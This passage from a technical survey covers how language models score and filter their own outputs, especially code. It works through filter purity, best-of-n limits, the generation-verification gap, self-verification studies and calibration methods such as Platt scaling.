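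The method set the number of answers to sample using the probabilities at the start of an answer, which already reflected how hard the question was. The probabilities near the end were more informative about the answer itself and were used to weight the votes. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 answers, and the method generated 82% fewer tokens. Most of that reduction came from the question-level score, which could not have been used to choose between two answers to the same question.

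### How purity depends on the problem

The purity of a filter depends on the problem as well as on the score. Suppose a share p of the model's programs for a problem are correct, and the filter accepts a share a of the correct programs and a share b of the wrong ones. Of all the programs, pa are correct and accepted, while (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. So

purity = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If a filter accepts 80% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, its purity on a problem where half of the programs are correct is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%. Where only 10% are correct, purity falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The filter separates correct programs from wrong ones equally well in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.80. But the harder problem has nine wrong programs for every correct one, so accepting even 20% of the wrong ones lets in more wrong programs than correct ones.

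The formula is easier to use as odds, the number of correct programs for each wrong one:

odds after filtering = p / (1 − p) × a / b.

This filter has a / b = 4, so it multiplies the odds by four on any problem. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 on the easier problem and from 1:9 to 4:9 on the harder one. Reaching 80% purity on the harder problem would require a / b = 36. If the filter still accepted 80% of the correct programs, it could accept only about 2% of the wrong ones.

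Pooling the two problems hides the difference. If the model writes 100 programs for each problem, the filter accepts 76, of which 48 are correct, for an overall purity of 63%. The hard problem accounts for 18 of the 28 wrong programs accepted and only 8 of the 48 correct ones.

In practice, a and b also vary between problems. Iyengar reports that the model scoring SWE-bench fixes was more lenient on easy issues. Values measured over a whole benchmark can therefore give the wrong purity for a particular problem.

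The ratio a / b also shows when asking again is worthwhile. Iyengar took answers that eight language models had judged and compared one randomly chosen verdict with a majority of nine. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the majority accepted more of the correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). The ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, so the extra calls didn't help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes accepting such answers more likely. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted 7% more of the correct answers and 25% fewer of the wrong ones in relative terms, so the extra verdicts helped.

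The formula also reconciles two findings about unit tests that seem to conflict. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that passed HumanEval's original tests and checked them with a much larger set. Among these programs, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the original tests, with 1.5% passing for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because the first is about purity, the share of passing programs that are correct, and the second is about b, the rate at which wrong programs pass.

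Both can be true because stronger models make fewer errors, even though those errors are harder to catch. Here a is 1, since the larger test set contains the original tests. With illustrative values for p, a model that is right 10% of the time with b = 1.5% has a purity of 88%, and one that is right 85% of the time with b = 31% has a purity of 95%.

### A limit that both uses share

The same formula limits best-of-n. Suppose a selector has only the yes-or-no signal above. It picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all of them if it accepted none. Let q = pa + (1 − p)b be the chance that the signal accepts any one candidate. With n candidates, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An accepted candidate is correct with probability pa / q, which is the purity. The selector's accuracy is therefore

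(pa / q) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) + p(1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

The last term covers the cases where the signal rejects everything and the random pick happens to be right. It vanishes as n grows, and so does (1 − q)ⁿ, which leaves pa / q. Iyengar proves the formula without the last term, counting a problem as failed when nothing is accepted. On the problem where 10% of programs are correct, the numbers are:

| Candidates sampled | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the selector returns a correct one |
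|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 30.5% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 30.8% |

With 64 candidates, there is almost always a working program, but the selector still returns a wrong one more than two-thirds of the time. Further sampling adds correct and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. So on any one problem, the chance that a selector with a yes-or-no signal returns a correct program approaches the share of correct programs among those accepted. A filter has that same share of correct programs in its output however many candidates are sampled.

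Most scores have more than two levels, and a selector then benefits from the order among accepted candidates too. The limit becomes the share of correct answers at the very top of the scale. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the two uses still meet. As a filter's cut-off rises, a and b both shrink, and under mild conditions their ratio settles at some value r. For a single problem, the filter's purity and the accuracy of best-of-n with ever larger n both approach

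pr / (pr + 1 − p).

The exception is a score whose highest values go only to correct answers, in which case both approach 100%.

The highest-scoring answers are not always the most reliable. Iyengar compared picking the answer that an ensemble of judges scored highest with using a single judge's verdict. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for the single verdict. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer did better. Many answers can also tie for the top score. When Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common grade was 10 for every model, so even the strictest cut-off accepted all the answers graded 10.

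For small n, the rest of the scale matters as well. From results by Dorner and colleagues, the gain from sampling two candidates instead of one works out as

p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1),

where the AUROC is the one within that problem. With an AUROC of 0.75, this is 12.5 percentage points when half of the programs are correct and 4.5 points when 10% are. Performance with a few samples says little about the limit, however. On one school mathematics question, several models used as judges gave almost the same best-of-n accuracy up to three samples and then diverged.

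Training can have the same limit on accuracy. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards an answer with 1 if its score clears a cut-off and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty goes to zero, the best possible model's answers to a given problem come to follow the same distribution as the original model's accepted answers. That model reproduces the accepted mistakes along with the correct answers, so its accuracy on that problem equals the filter's purity, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

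### What each mistake costs

The two uses differ more in how much harm a mistake does. Every program for problem C is wrong, so ranking them badly does no harm when selecting an output. When filtering, however, each program accepted becomes a wrong training target, and the filter accepts four of them using the original scores.

A selector's ranking matters only on problems with both correct and wrong candidates, and these can be a minority. In one collection studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted each of 6,306 software tasks repeatedly, and only 27.6% of the tasks had both a success and a failure. On the rest, every selector would have had the same result, but a filter would still have had to reject the failures on tasks where every attempt failed. With more attempts, some of those tasks would also have had a success.

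When a selector is allowed to return no program, returning a wrong one is worse than returning none. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this by sampling programs until one passed HumanEval's original tests. They scored a correct program as +1, no program as 0 and a wrong program as a penalty. Even if computation were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts for a weak model was zero.

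Rejecting correct programs is also a problem, but a developer filtering training data can usually make up for it by sampling more. In the 80%/20% example, the developer needs an average of 2.5 samples for each correct program accepted when half of the samples are correct, and 12.5 when 10% are. A user waiting for an answer may have only one sample. Iyengar found that rejecting SWE-bench fixes with a score below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made a single attempt, because there was nothing to replace the correct fixes that were rejected. Iyengar's proposed method for setting the cut-off used none for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

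A model trained on wrongly accepted programs could learn poor style as well as bugs. In the HumanEval experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, programs that passed the original tests but were wrong followed naming, commenting and length guidelines less well than correct ones.

### Keeping the best program for every problem

A developer can also use a selector to build training data by keeping only the top-scoring program for each problem. This needs no threshold shared across problems, so the scores have to be comparable only within a problem. InverseCoder, which trains code models on data they generate themselves, applies a similar rule to instructions. The model writes several instructions for each existing piece of code, and InverseCoder keeps the one the model scores highest.

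With the original scores, this rule keeps one program each for A, B and C. Two of the three are correct, so its purity is 67%, compared with 37.5% for the filter at 0.75. It also keeps the working program for B, which the filter rejected. The rule's purity always equals the selector's accuracy on the same problems, so it can't exceed pass@n. If none of the candidates work for 30% of the problems, at least 30% of the training examples will be wrong, however good the ranking is.

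Keeping more programs per problem lowers the share that are correct. Keeping the top two for each problem gives three correct programs out of six, and keeping all four gives four out of twelve. Song and colleagues describe filters that accept a fixed share of answers as an alternative to a fixed cut-off. Like keeping only the best program, applying such a filter to each problem separately does not require scores to be comparable across problems, but it must accept something even when every answer is wrong.

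If the top program must also clear a cut-off, scores again need to be comparable across problems. In the example, a cut-off of 0.75 removes the working program for B and keeps the wrong one for C, so purity drops to 50%.

Combining two scores works better because each is used for the task it suits. A developer can use the pass rates to drop problems below 0.2, which removes C, and then use the original scores to pick the best program for A and for B. Both of those programs are correct. The pass rates in the example come from an answer key, so a developer without one would need an estimate, such as P(IK) or the agreement among samples. Agreement would fail to remove C if its four programs all shared the same bug.

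### What a high cut-off leaves out

Raising the cut-off tends to increase purity, but it can also remove the hard problems. At a cut-off of 0.92, the example filter reaches 100% purity but keeps no programs for problem B. This can happen even with a perfectly calibrated score. If the score reflects only how hard each problem is, a cut-off of 0.5 removes every program, correct or not, for problems that the model solves less than half the time. Those problems have the most room for improvement. Training can add at most 5 percentage points on a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, but up to 75 points on problem B.

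Sampling more programs for hard problems increases the number accepted but not the share that are correct. With the 80%/20% filter, a developer could keep sampling until the problem with a 10% pass rate had as many accepted programs as the one with a 50% pass rate, but about 69% of the added programs would be wrong. Balancing the set across problems can therefore lower the overall share of correct programs.

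Variety within a problem can shrink as well. Problem A has three correct programs, which may use different methods, and the best-program rule keeps only one. If the score is based on token probabilities, the rule will tend to keep the program written in the most common style. This loss of variety can build up over several rounds of training. Song and colleagues saw pass@k fall for large k, and suggest that their models failed to recognise rare correct answers.

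Purity does not measure how many problems have at least one correct program in the training data, so it is useful to report that share as well. In the example, the original scores give a share of one in three with a cut-off of either 0.75 or 0.92, although purity rises from 37.5% to 100% between them. Keeping the top-ranked program for every problem raises the share to two in three.

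## When judging adds information to generating

Selecting or filtering outputs by self-evaluation helps only if the model's scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is not obvious that they should, because the same weights produce both the answer and the score. A model that can recognise a correct program might be expected to write one. The usual reply assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and that a model can benefit from this when judging its own outputs.

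### Is checking easier?

In sudoku, the standard example, checking a completed grid means reading each row, column and box once, while filling one in can take a long search. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Variation in Verification* that factoring is similar, since multiplying two proposed factors is trivial compared with finding them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to reasoning in general. The solver has to find a whole chain of deductions from the problem to the conclusion, while the checker only has to confirm that each step follows.

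The argument that checking is easier than generating is weaker when a model judges a program without running it. A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but a program has to behave correctly on inputs that nobody has listed. A model that only reads the code must work out how it behaves on those inputs, which can be as hard as writing the program.

### The generation-verification gap

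*Mind the Gap* tests both premises with a single number. Let f(y | x) be the probability that model f gives answer y to problem x, and let J(f) be the average quality of its answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, J(f) is the model's accuracy. A verifier g gives each answer a score s(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Song and colleagues define a reweighted distribution,

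f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(s(x, y)),

where the probabilities for each problem again sum to one. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

When a model judges its own answers, g and f are the same model.

In an example from the paper, someone earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The model writes five answers, three of which reach the correct $10. The verifier accepts two of those three and one of the two wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

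For a filter on one problem, the gap is the purity minus p, the share of answers that were correct to begin with. With a and b again the shares of correct and wrong answers that the filter accepts,

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is positive when the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. It is zero if the answers are all correct or all wrong.

The relative gap adjusts for how much room is left to improve. It divides each problem's gap by the best possible quality minus the current average, then averages the results over problems. In the babysitting example, it is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%.

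The reweighted distribution applies whether a score is used to select outputs or to train the model. A system that samples until the verifier accepts an answer returns a draw from this distribution, with w equal to 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Fine-tuning on the accepted answers trains the model toward the same distribution for each problem. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model has a target of the same form, with w = exp(s/β). For a given weighting, the gap is therefore both the quality gained by selection and the improvement that one round of training can aim for. If training falls short of its target by ε in average quality, the model improves by the gap minus ε.

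Training can also produce gains that the gap does not measure. After one round, Qwen-1.5-7B and 14B scored higher than their original accuracy plus the gap, because they had learned to write answers in the format the benchmark required. The gap also weights every problem equally, so it does not show when a filter takes most of its training examples from a few easy problems.

### Which checks produce a gap

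Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from base models, which have been trained only to predict text, in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They compared four kinds of check:

- Multiple choice is P(True) with the words "Correct" and "Incorrect".
- Binary chain of thought has the model reason in writing and then give a verdict.
- Scored chain of thought has it reason and then give a grade from 1 to 10.
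- A tournament has it compare answers in pairs and eliminate the losers.

The multiple-choice check was inconsistent across models. On GSM8K, using it to keep the top fifth of answers to each problem gave a gap of 7.4 points for Qwen-1.5-7B and −5.6 points for the 14B model. The binary verdict after written reasoning gave gaps of 4.1 and 1.8 points, respectively. For some of the smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5-0.5B, almost every check had a gap of about zero or below, even though that model solved 11% of the problems.

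With suitable checks, the relative gap grew with the computation used in pretraining. Scored chain of thought showed this most clearly. The Qwen-2 results on GSM8K, accepting grades of 8 or higher, were:

| Model size | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

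The absolute gap shows no such trend, because larger models make fewer errors to remove. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the pattern is not exact. For Qwen-1.5, the relative gap fell from 6.9% at 4B to 5.5% at 7B, then rose to 15.0% at 72B. Two families of instruction-tuned models, Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct, did not follow the pattern at all. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier seen P(True) improve with scale, also mainly in models without further training.

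Combining checks can help because they make different mistakes. For Qwen-1.5-7B, Song and colleagues measured gaps of 7.5 points with multiple choice and 4.0 with the binary verdict. Accepting only answers that passed both raised the gap to 9.0. But for the 14B model, where multiple choice did badly, adding the binary verdict only moved the gap from −6.1 to −5.7.

### Tasks with little or no gap

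On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model, including those that answered more than 40% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a check adds little.

Later work complicates that explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual gaps between judging and generating from computational ones, as in sudoku, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising great prose without being able to write it. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with enough training. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on basketball scores from around 2013, producing the right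 score 50% of the time but accepting it 80% of the time and rejecting a false one 88% of the time.

If GPT-5.4 rejected its own wrong scores that often, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. But the researchers supplied the false scores. A model's own wrong answers may be harder to reject, because the model already assigned them enough probability to generate them. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own answers, so their results are compatible with the lack of a gap on Natural Questions.

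Another limit is that an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17.0 points, but Qwen-2-7B had no gap and Llama-3-70B had a slightly negative one. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen mathematics being checked during pretraining, but not sudoku.

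### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the second premise more directly by asking a model to pick the best of its own answers. The model first sampled four answers at temperature 0.7, and the researchers scored one at random to measure ordinary generation. Then the same model saw all four and named the best, and the researchers scored its choice. Because both scores come from the same four answers, a model that chose blindly would, on average, score the same both times.

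The tests covered 14 models, from Phi-3-mini and several Llama models to GPT-4-turbo. On average, models scored 0.8 points lower when choosing an answer than when generating one on GSM8K, 1.0 points lower on TriviaQA and 0.1 points higher on TruthfulQA. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses to instructions out of 10, they scored 0.06 lower when choosing. Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on TriviaQA: Llama-2-70B rose from 53.2% to 56.4%, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1% to 69.2%. Adding more worked examples or written reasoning to the prompt did not consistently help.

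The averages make choosing look somewhat worse than it was. Llama-2-7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on TriviaQA, and without that model the average change on the task would be +0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues report in their appendix that about 26% of the model's choices were unusable because they did not name an option. The researchers gave these responses the score of the worst candidate. Small gains could also go undetected. Llama-2-70B's 2.2-point improvement on GSM8K, for example, had a p-value of 0.12. The strongest models improved slightly on nearly every task.

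Five base models appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison on GSM8K. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Choosing one of four (Jiang and colleagues) | Keeping grades of 8 or higher (Song and colleagues) | Keeping the top fifth by multiple choice (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
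| Llama-2-70B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The two sets of results mostly differ in size, and only Llama-3-8B shows a sharp conflict. Some of the difference comes from method. Song and colleagues reported the cut-offs that worked best, which favours a larger gap, while Jiang and colleagues penalised unusable choices. Naming the best of four answers in one long prompt may also be harder than grading them one at a time. That can't fully explain the difference, because two Llama-2 chat models did little or no better when they graded each answer separately. On GSM8K, the 70B version scored 37.9% by grading separately, 36.6% by choosing, and 42.5% by ordinary generation.

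The conclusions are also compatible. Jiang and colleagues deny that models are *reliably* better at choosing than at generating across tasks. Song and colleagues found an average gain on mathematics for most medium and large base models, and almost none on factual questions. A gain of a few points on one task and a loss on another would be consistent with both studies.

### Why a model's own mistakes are hard to catch

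Models choose between answers better when the wrong ones are easier to spot. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, choosing an answer beat generating one by a large margin. Multiplying or dividing the wrong GSM8K answers by 100 also helped. So the models could tell good answers from bad ones, but had trouble recognizing their own mistakes.

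One reason, Kadavath and colleagues suggested, is that a model's own answers may lie close to its decision boundary. The model mostly samples answers to which it assigns a fair probability, so it rarely writes one that it could easily recognise as wrong.

A second reason is that the misunderstanding that caused an error can also lead the model to miss it. A model that has wrongly learned that Python sets stay sorted may turn a sorted list back into a set, as program B in the four-program table does, and then accept the program because it applies the same rule when checking. Other errors are slips, where sampling happened to draw an unlikely token. A model can catch these on a second reading because nothing it has learned supports them.

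*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for shared errors using questions about medical images. All six verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each model's errors are. Without that adjustment, errors that are hard for any verifier to find can be mistaken for shared ones. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own responses, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's responses, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. *Variation in Verification* reports the same general effect across 15 models, with errors harder to detect when a stronger model made them.

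A different verifier can therefore help if it is capable enough. With multiple-choice verification, Song and colleagues measured a gap of 4.7 points when Qwen-2-7B judged its own GSM8K answers and 11.5 points when the 72B model judged them. When the 0.5B model judged the 72B model's answers, the gap was −4.1 points. The 72B verifier was both larger than Qwen-2-7B and a different model, so these comparisons cannot show how much each difference helped.

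*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares models within and across families. The researchers measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. Across 21 post-trained models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from judging their own answers and most from using a verifier from another family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Because verifier gain pools different problems, some of it may come from accepting answers to easy problems more often. However, it predicted the improvement well when the researchers resampled answers until the verifier accepted one.

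Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, which seems to conflict with the growth in the relative gap that Song and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues suggest that these newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If so, judging the answer afterwards repeats a check the model has already made. More elaborate checks can still help. The three-stage procedure raised Qwen3-4B's AIME score by almost nine points.

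Training can also improve judging directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model only to check its solutions made it better at solving problems, but training it to solve problems did not make it better at checking its solutions, even on the same task.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. When the models gave binary verdicts after written reasoning, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. With multiple choice, the gap fell almost to zero after one round. A plausible explanation is that the early rounds remove the slips a model can detect, so the errors that remain are misunderstandings it can't detect.

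The answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen-1.5-7B with two other verifiers. Pass@k at large k did not fall when they filtered with the answer key, but it fell again when they filtered with the 72B model, because on some questions the smaller model converged on wrong answers that the larger one had accepted.

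## How well models judge their own code

Most of the evidence on whether models can check their own answers comes from mathematics and trivia. For code, the broadest measurements come from Bouchard and colleagues' functional entropy study. Five models from Google and OpenAI each wrote one program per problem for 1,711 problems: 1,055 contest problems in Python (LiveCodeBench), 386 basic exercises in Java (MultiPL-E) and 270 database queries in SQL (LiveSQLBench). The researchers scored every program in several ways, then compared the scores with test results or, for SQL, the output of a reference query.

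The table shows the AUROC on the Python problems. The sequence probability here is the length-normalised kind.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 91% | 87% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.691 | 0.761 | 0.729 | 0.757 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.705 | 0.738 |
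| Stated confidence | 0.716 | 0.795 | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.725 |
| P(True) | 0.815 | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.752 |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.826 | 0.867 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.859 |

P(True) did fairly well on Python. It beat both stated confidence and sequence probability for three of the five models, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it came close to the functional equivalence rate. Stated confidence was erratic, ranging from 0.597 to 0.795. P(True) was less dependable in the other languages, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.69 on Java and 0.65 to 0.82 on SQL, although it was the best method on SQL for GPT-4o and Flash-Lite. Measures of functional agreement performed best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language.

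### How functional agreement works

The functional equivalence rate measures agreement as the share of ten extra programs that a model judges to give the same outputs as the original on all valid inputs.

Functional entropy sorts all eleven programs into groups that behave alike and measures how spread out the groups are. If P(C) is the share of programs in group C and m is the number of extra samples, the score is

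1 − H / log(m + 1), where H = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

Functional entropy gives one score per problem, so it cannot be used to choose among programs for the same problem. Suppose the eleven programs form groups of eight, two and one. The functional entropy score is 0.68 whichever group the original program belongs to, but the original program's equivalence rate is 7/10 if it is in the group of eight and 0 if it is in the group of one.

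On Python, functional entropy did about as well as the equivalence rate, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This is possible because the study scored only one program per problem, so its AUROC figures don't measure how well a score ranks candidates for the same problem.

Functional agreement is only partly self-evaluation here, because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether programs were equivalent for all five models. Replacing it with Flash-Lite changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, while replacing it with GPT-4o-mini lowered the AUROC by up to 0.07. The method takes more compute than P(True), which needs no extra programs, but sampling five extra programs gave most of the benefit of sampling ten.

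Almost every method did worse on Java than on Python. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's repetitive boilerplate makes the samples less varied. The benchmark may be another reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python contest problems but only 53% of these basic Java exercises. If some of those failures come from ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests, a model would have little chance of predicting them from its code. The Java exercises may also vary less in difficulty than the contest problems, which would leave smaller differences for a problem-level score to detect.

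### Good order, poor scale

A developer who wants to know how many accepted programs will work needs scores that are calibrated as well as scores that rank programs correctly. The next table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the Python problems. The top row, calculated from the study's rounded figures, shows the Brier score if every program were given the model's pass@1 as its score.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
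|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.221 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Sequence probability | 0.078 | 0.109 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.348 |
| Stated confidence | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| P(True) | 0.086 | 0.111 | 0.212 | 0.290 | 0.348 |
| Functional entropy | 0.104 | 0.092 | 0.145 | 0.153 | 0.152 |

Measured by Brier score, P(True) does about as well as a constant score for the two strongest models, slightly better for Flash-Lite and clearly worse for both OpenAI models. GPT-4o's P(True) ranks correct programs above wrong ones 82% of the time, yet giving every program 0.56 would produce a better Brier score.

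On Python, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 to 0.35 for P(True), 0.06 to 0.30 for stated confidence, and 0.04 to 0.15 for functional entropy. On Java and SQL, P(True) had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on Java, P(True) had a Brier score and an ECE of 0.466. Giving every program a score of 1 would have produced 0.49 on both measures, so the model was approving nearly every program.

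A score based on token probabilities can be well calibrated but bad at telling working programs from broken ones, or the reverse. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, sequence probability had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.015, because its scores happened to lie close to the 91% pass rate. But its AUROC was only 0.580, so it barely separated the programs that passed from those that failed. Minimum token probability had an ECE of 0.824 for the same model, because a long program nearly always contains at least one unlikely token even when it works. Its AUROC was higher, at 0.762, so it would have made the better filter with a suitable cut-off.

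### What labelled data can repair

Earlier models were also poorly calibrated. In 2024, Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing single lines in real projects and repairing one-line bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of token-probability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Only 52% of high-probability line completions passed the tests, compared with about a third of all completions. High-probability completions were therefore more likely to pass, but much less likely than their scores implied.

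Asking the model gave inconsistent results. With a true-or-false question, Codex had an ECE of 0.02 on one set of bug repairs and 0.50 on a set of basic Python exercises. Even the 0.02 is less impressive than it looks, because the Brier score was only 3% better than a constant score would achieve. Spiess and colleagues call this relative improvement the skill score:

skill = (constant's Brier score − actual Brier score) / constant's Brier score.

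A skill of 0 means the scores are no better than the constant, and a negative skill means they are worse. Before any correction, the best skill in the study was about 0.05.

The standard correction is Platt scaling. It takes answers that someone has already tested and fits two numbers, a and b, that convert a raw score s into a probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln s + b))).

With illustrative values of a = 12 and b = 0.2, a raw score of 0.98 becomes 0.49 and a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.26. Overconfident scores for line completions need to be lowered in this way.

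Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of that improvement did not make the scores more useful. If a score has no relation to correctness, the best fit moves every value to the overall pass rate. ECE then falls to near zero, but the score cannot separate correct code from incorrect code. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". The skill score helps distinguish it from real improvement. For GPT-3.5's sequence probability on HumanEval, skill rose from −1.70 to 0.15. For its stated confidence, skill after scaling was near zero or below on every task, and no score gained much skill on bug repair.

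Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores as long as the slope a is positive, so it cannot improve the AUROC or a selector's choices. A single curve also cannot fix scores that are too high on some problems and too low on others.

A fitted curve transfers better between similar tasks. Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-3.5's renormalised P(True) on one set of function-writing problems and applied it to another, and average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted sequence probability on line completions and applied the curve to function writing, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. GPT-3.5 got about 33% of the lines right but 65–72% of the functions. Sequence probability also falls with length, so the same value means something different for a line and a whole function.

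Rescaling requires a modest amount of labelled data. Rescaled scores sometimes needed more than 64 tested examples to beat the constant, and they kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. Labelled examples can also go into the prompt. For line completion, P(True) had a skill of −0.29 when the prompt included five random examples with their verdicts. Choosing the five most similar examples with a text-search method raised the skill to 0.08, and Platt scaling then raised it to 0.15. That was the best result on this task, but it requires a large store of tested completions to search.

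A developer can also use labels to set a cut-off on the model's scores directly, without converting them into probabilities. Chen and Li (2026) did this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, with a version of Qwen3-8B they had further trained on mathematics. They wanted the model to submit a wrong program on at most 6.5% of LiveCodeBench problems, on average. Using 300 tested problems, they set the cut-off so that no more than 18 wrong programs would pass. On 300 new problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, wrong submissions fell from 11.8% to 4.8%, and correct ones from 62.8% to 54.7%. With half that token limit, wrong submissions were 7.3%, above the target. This can happen because the guarantee holds only on average over many draws of problems.

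Cut-offs have the same transfer problem as Platt scaling. In the mathematics experiments, a smaller model using a cut-off from one benchmark submitted wrong answers to 10–13% of the problems in a harder benchmark.

### What is different about code

Methods designed for prose can fail on code, because changing one character can alter what a program does and rewriting every line may not. Answers are commonly compared using a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. When Bouchard and colleagues applied such a model to programs, it put nearly all of them in one group, whether or not they behaved alike. On Python, the resulting entropy score had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the models and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing the inference model with one that judged behaviour gave the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

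Textual similarity is still somewhat useful. CodeBLEU, which compares the wording, syntax and data flow of two programs, had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on Python when the researchers used it to measure agreement. When a model writes ten programs with much the same structure, they probably share one approach, which is often the right one on contest problems.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so the judge has to approximate. Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge's groups by running the programs. Programs it grouped together did behave alike, with a precision of at least 93%. It more often separated programs that behaved the same, doing so for 10–18% of them in Python and possibly as many as 45% in SQL. These wrong separations make the model look less certain than it is.

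A program's likelihood score also depends mostly on a few of its tokens. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A program's average surprise is the negative logarithm of its length-normalised probability. After "for i in", most of what follows is nearly certain, so it adds almost nothing to the total. In Chen and Li's LiveCodeBench programs, the most surprising 10% of code tokens accounted for 96–97% of the total surprise.

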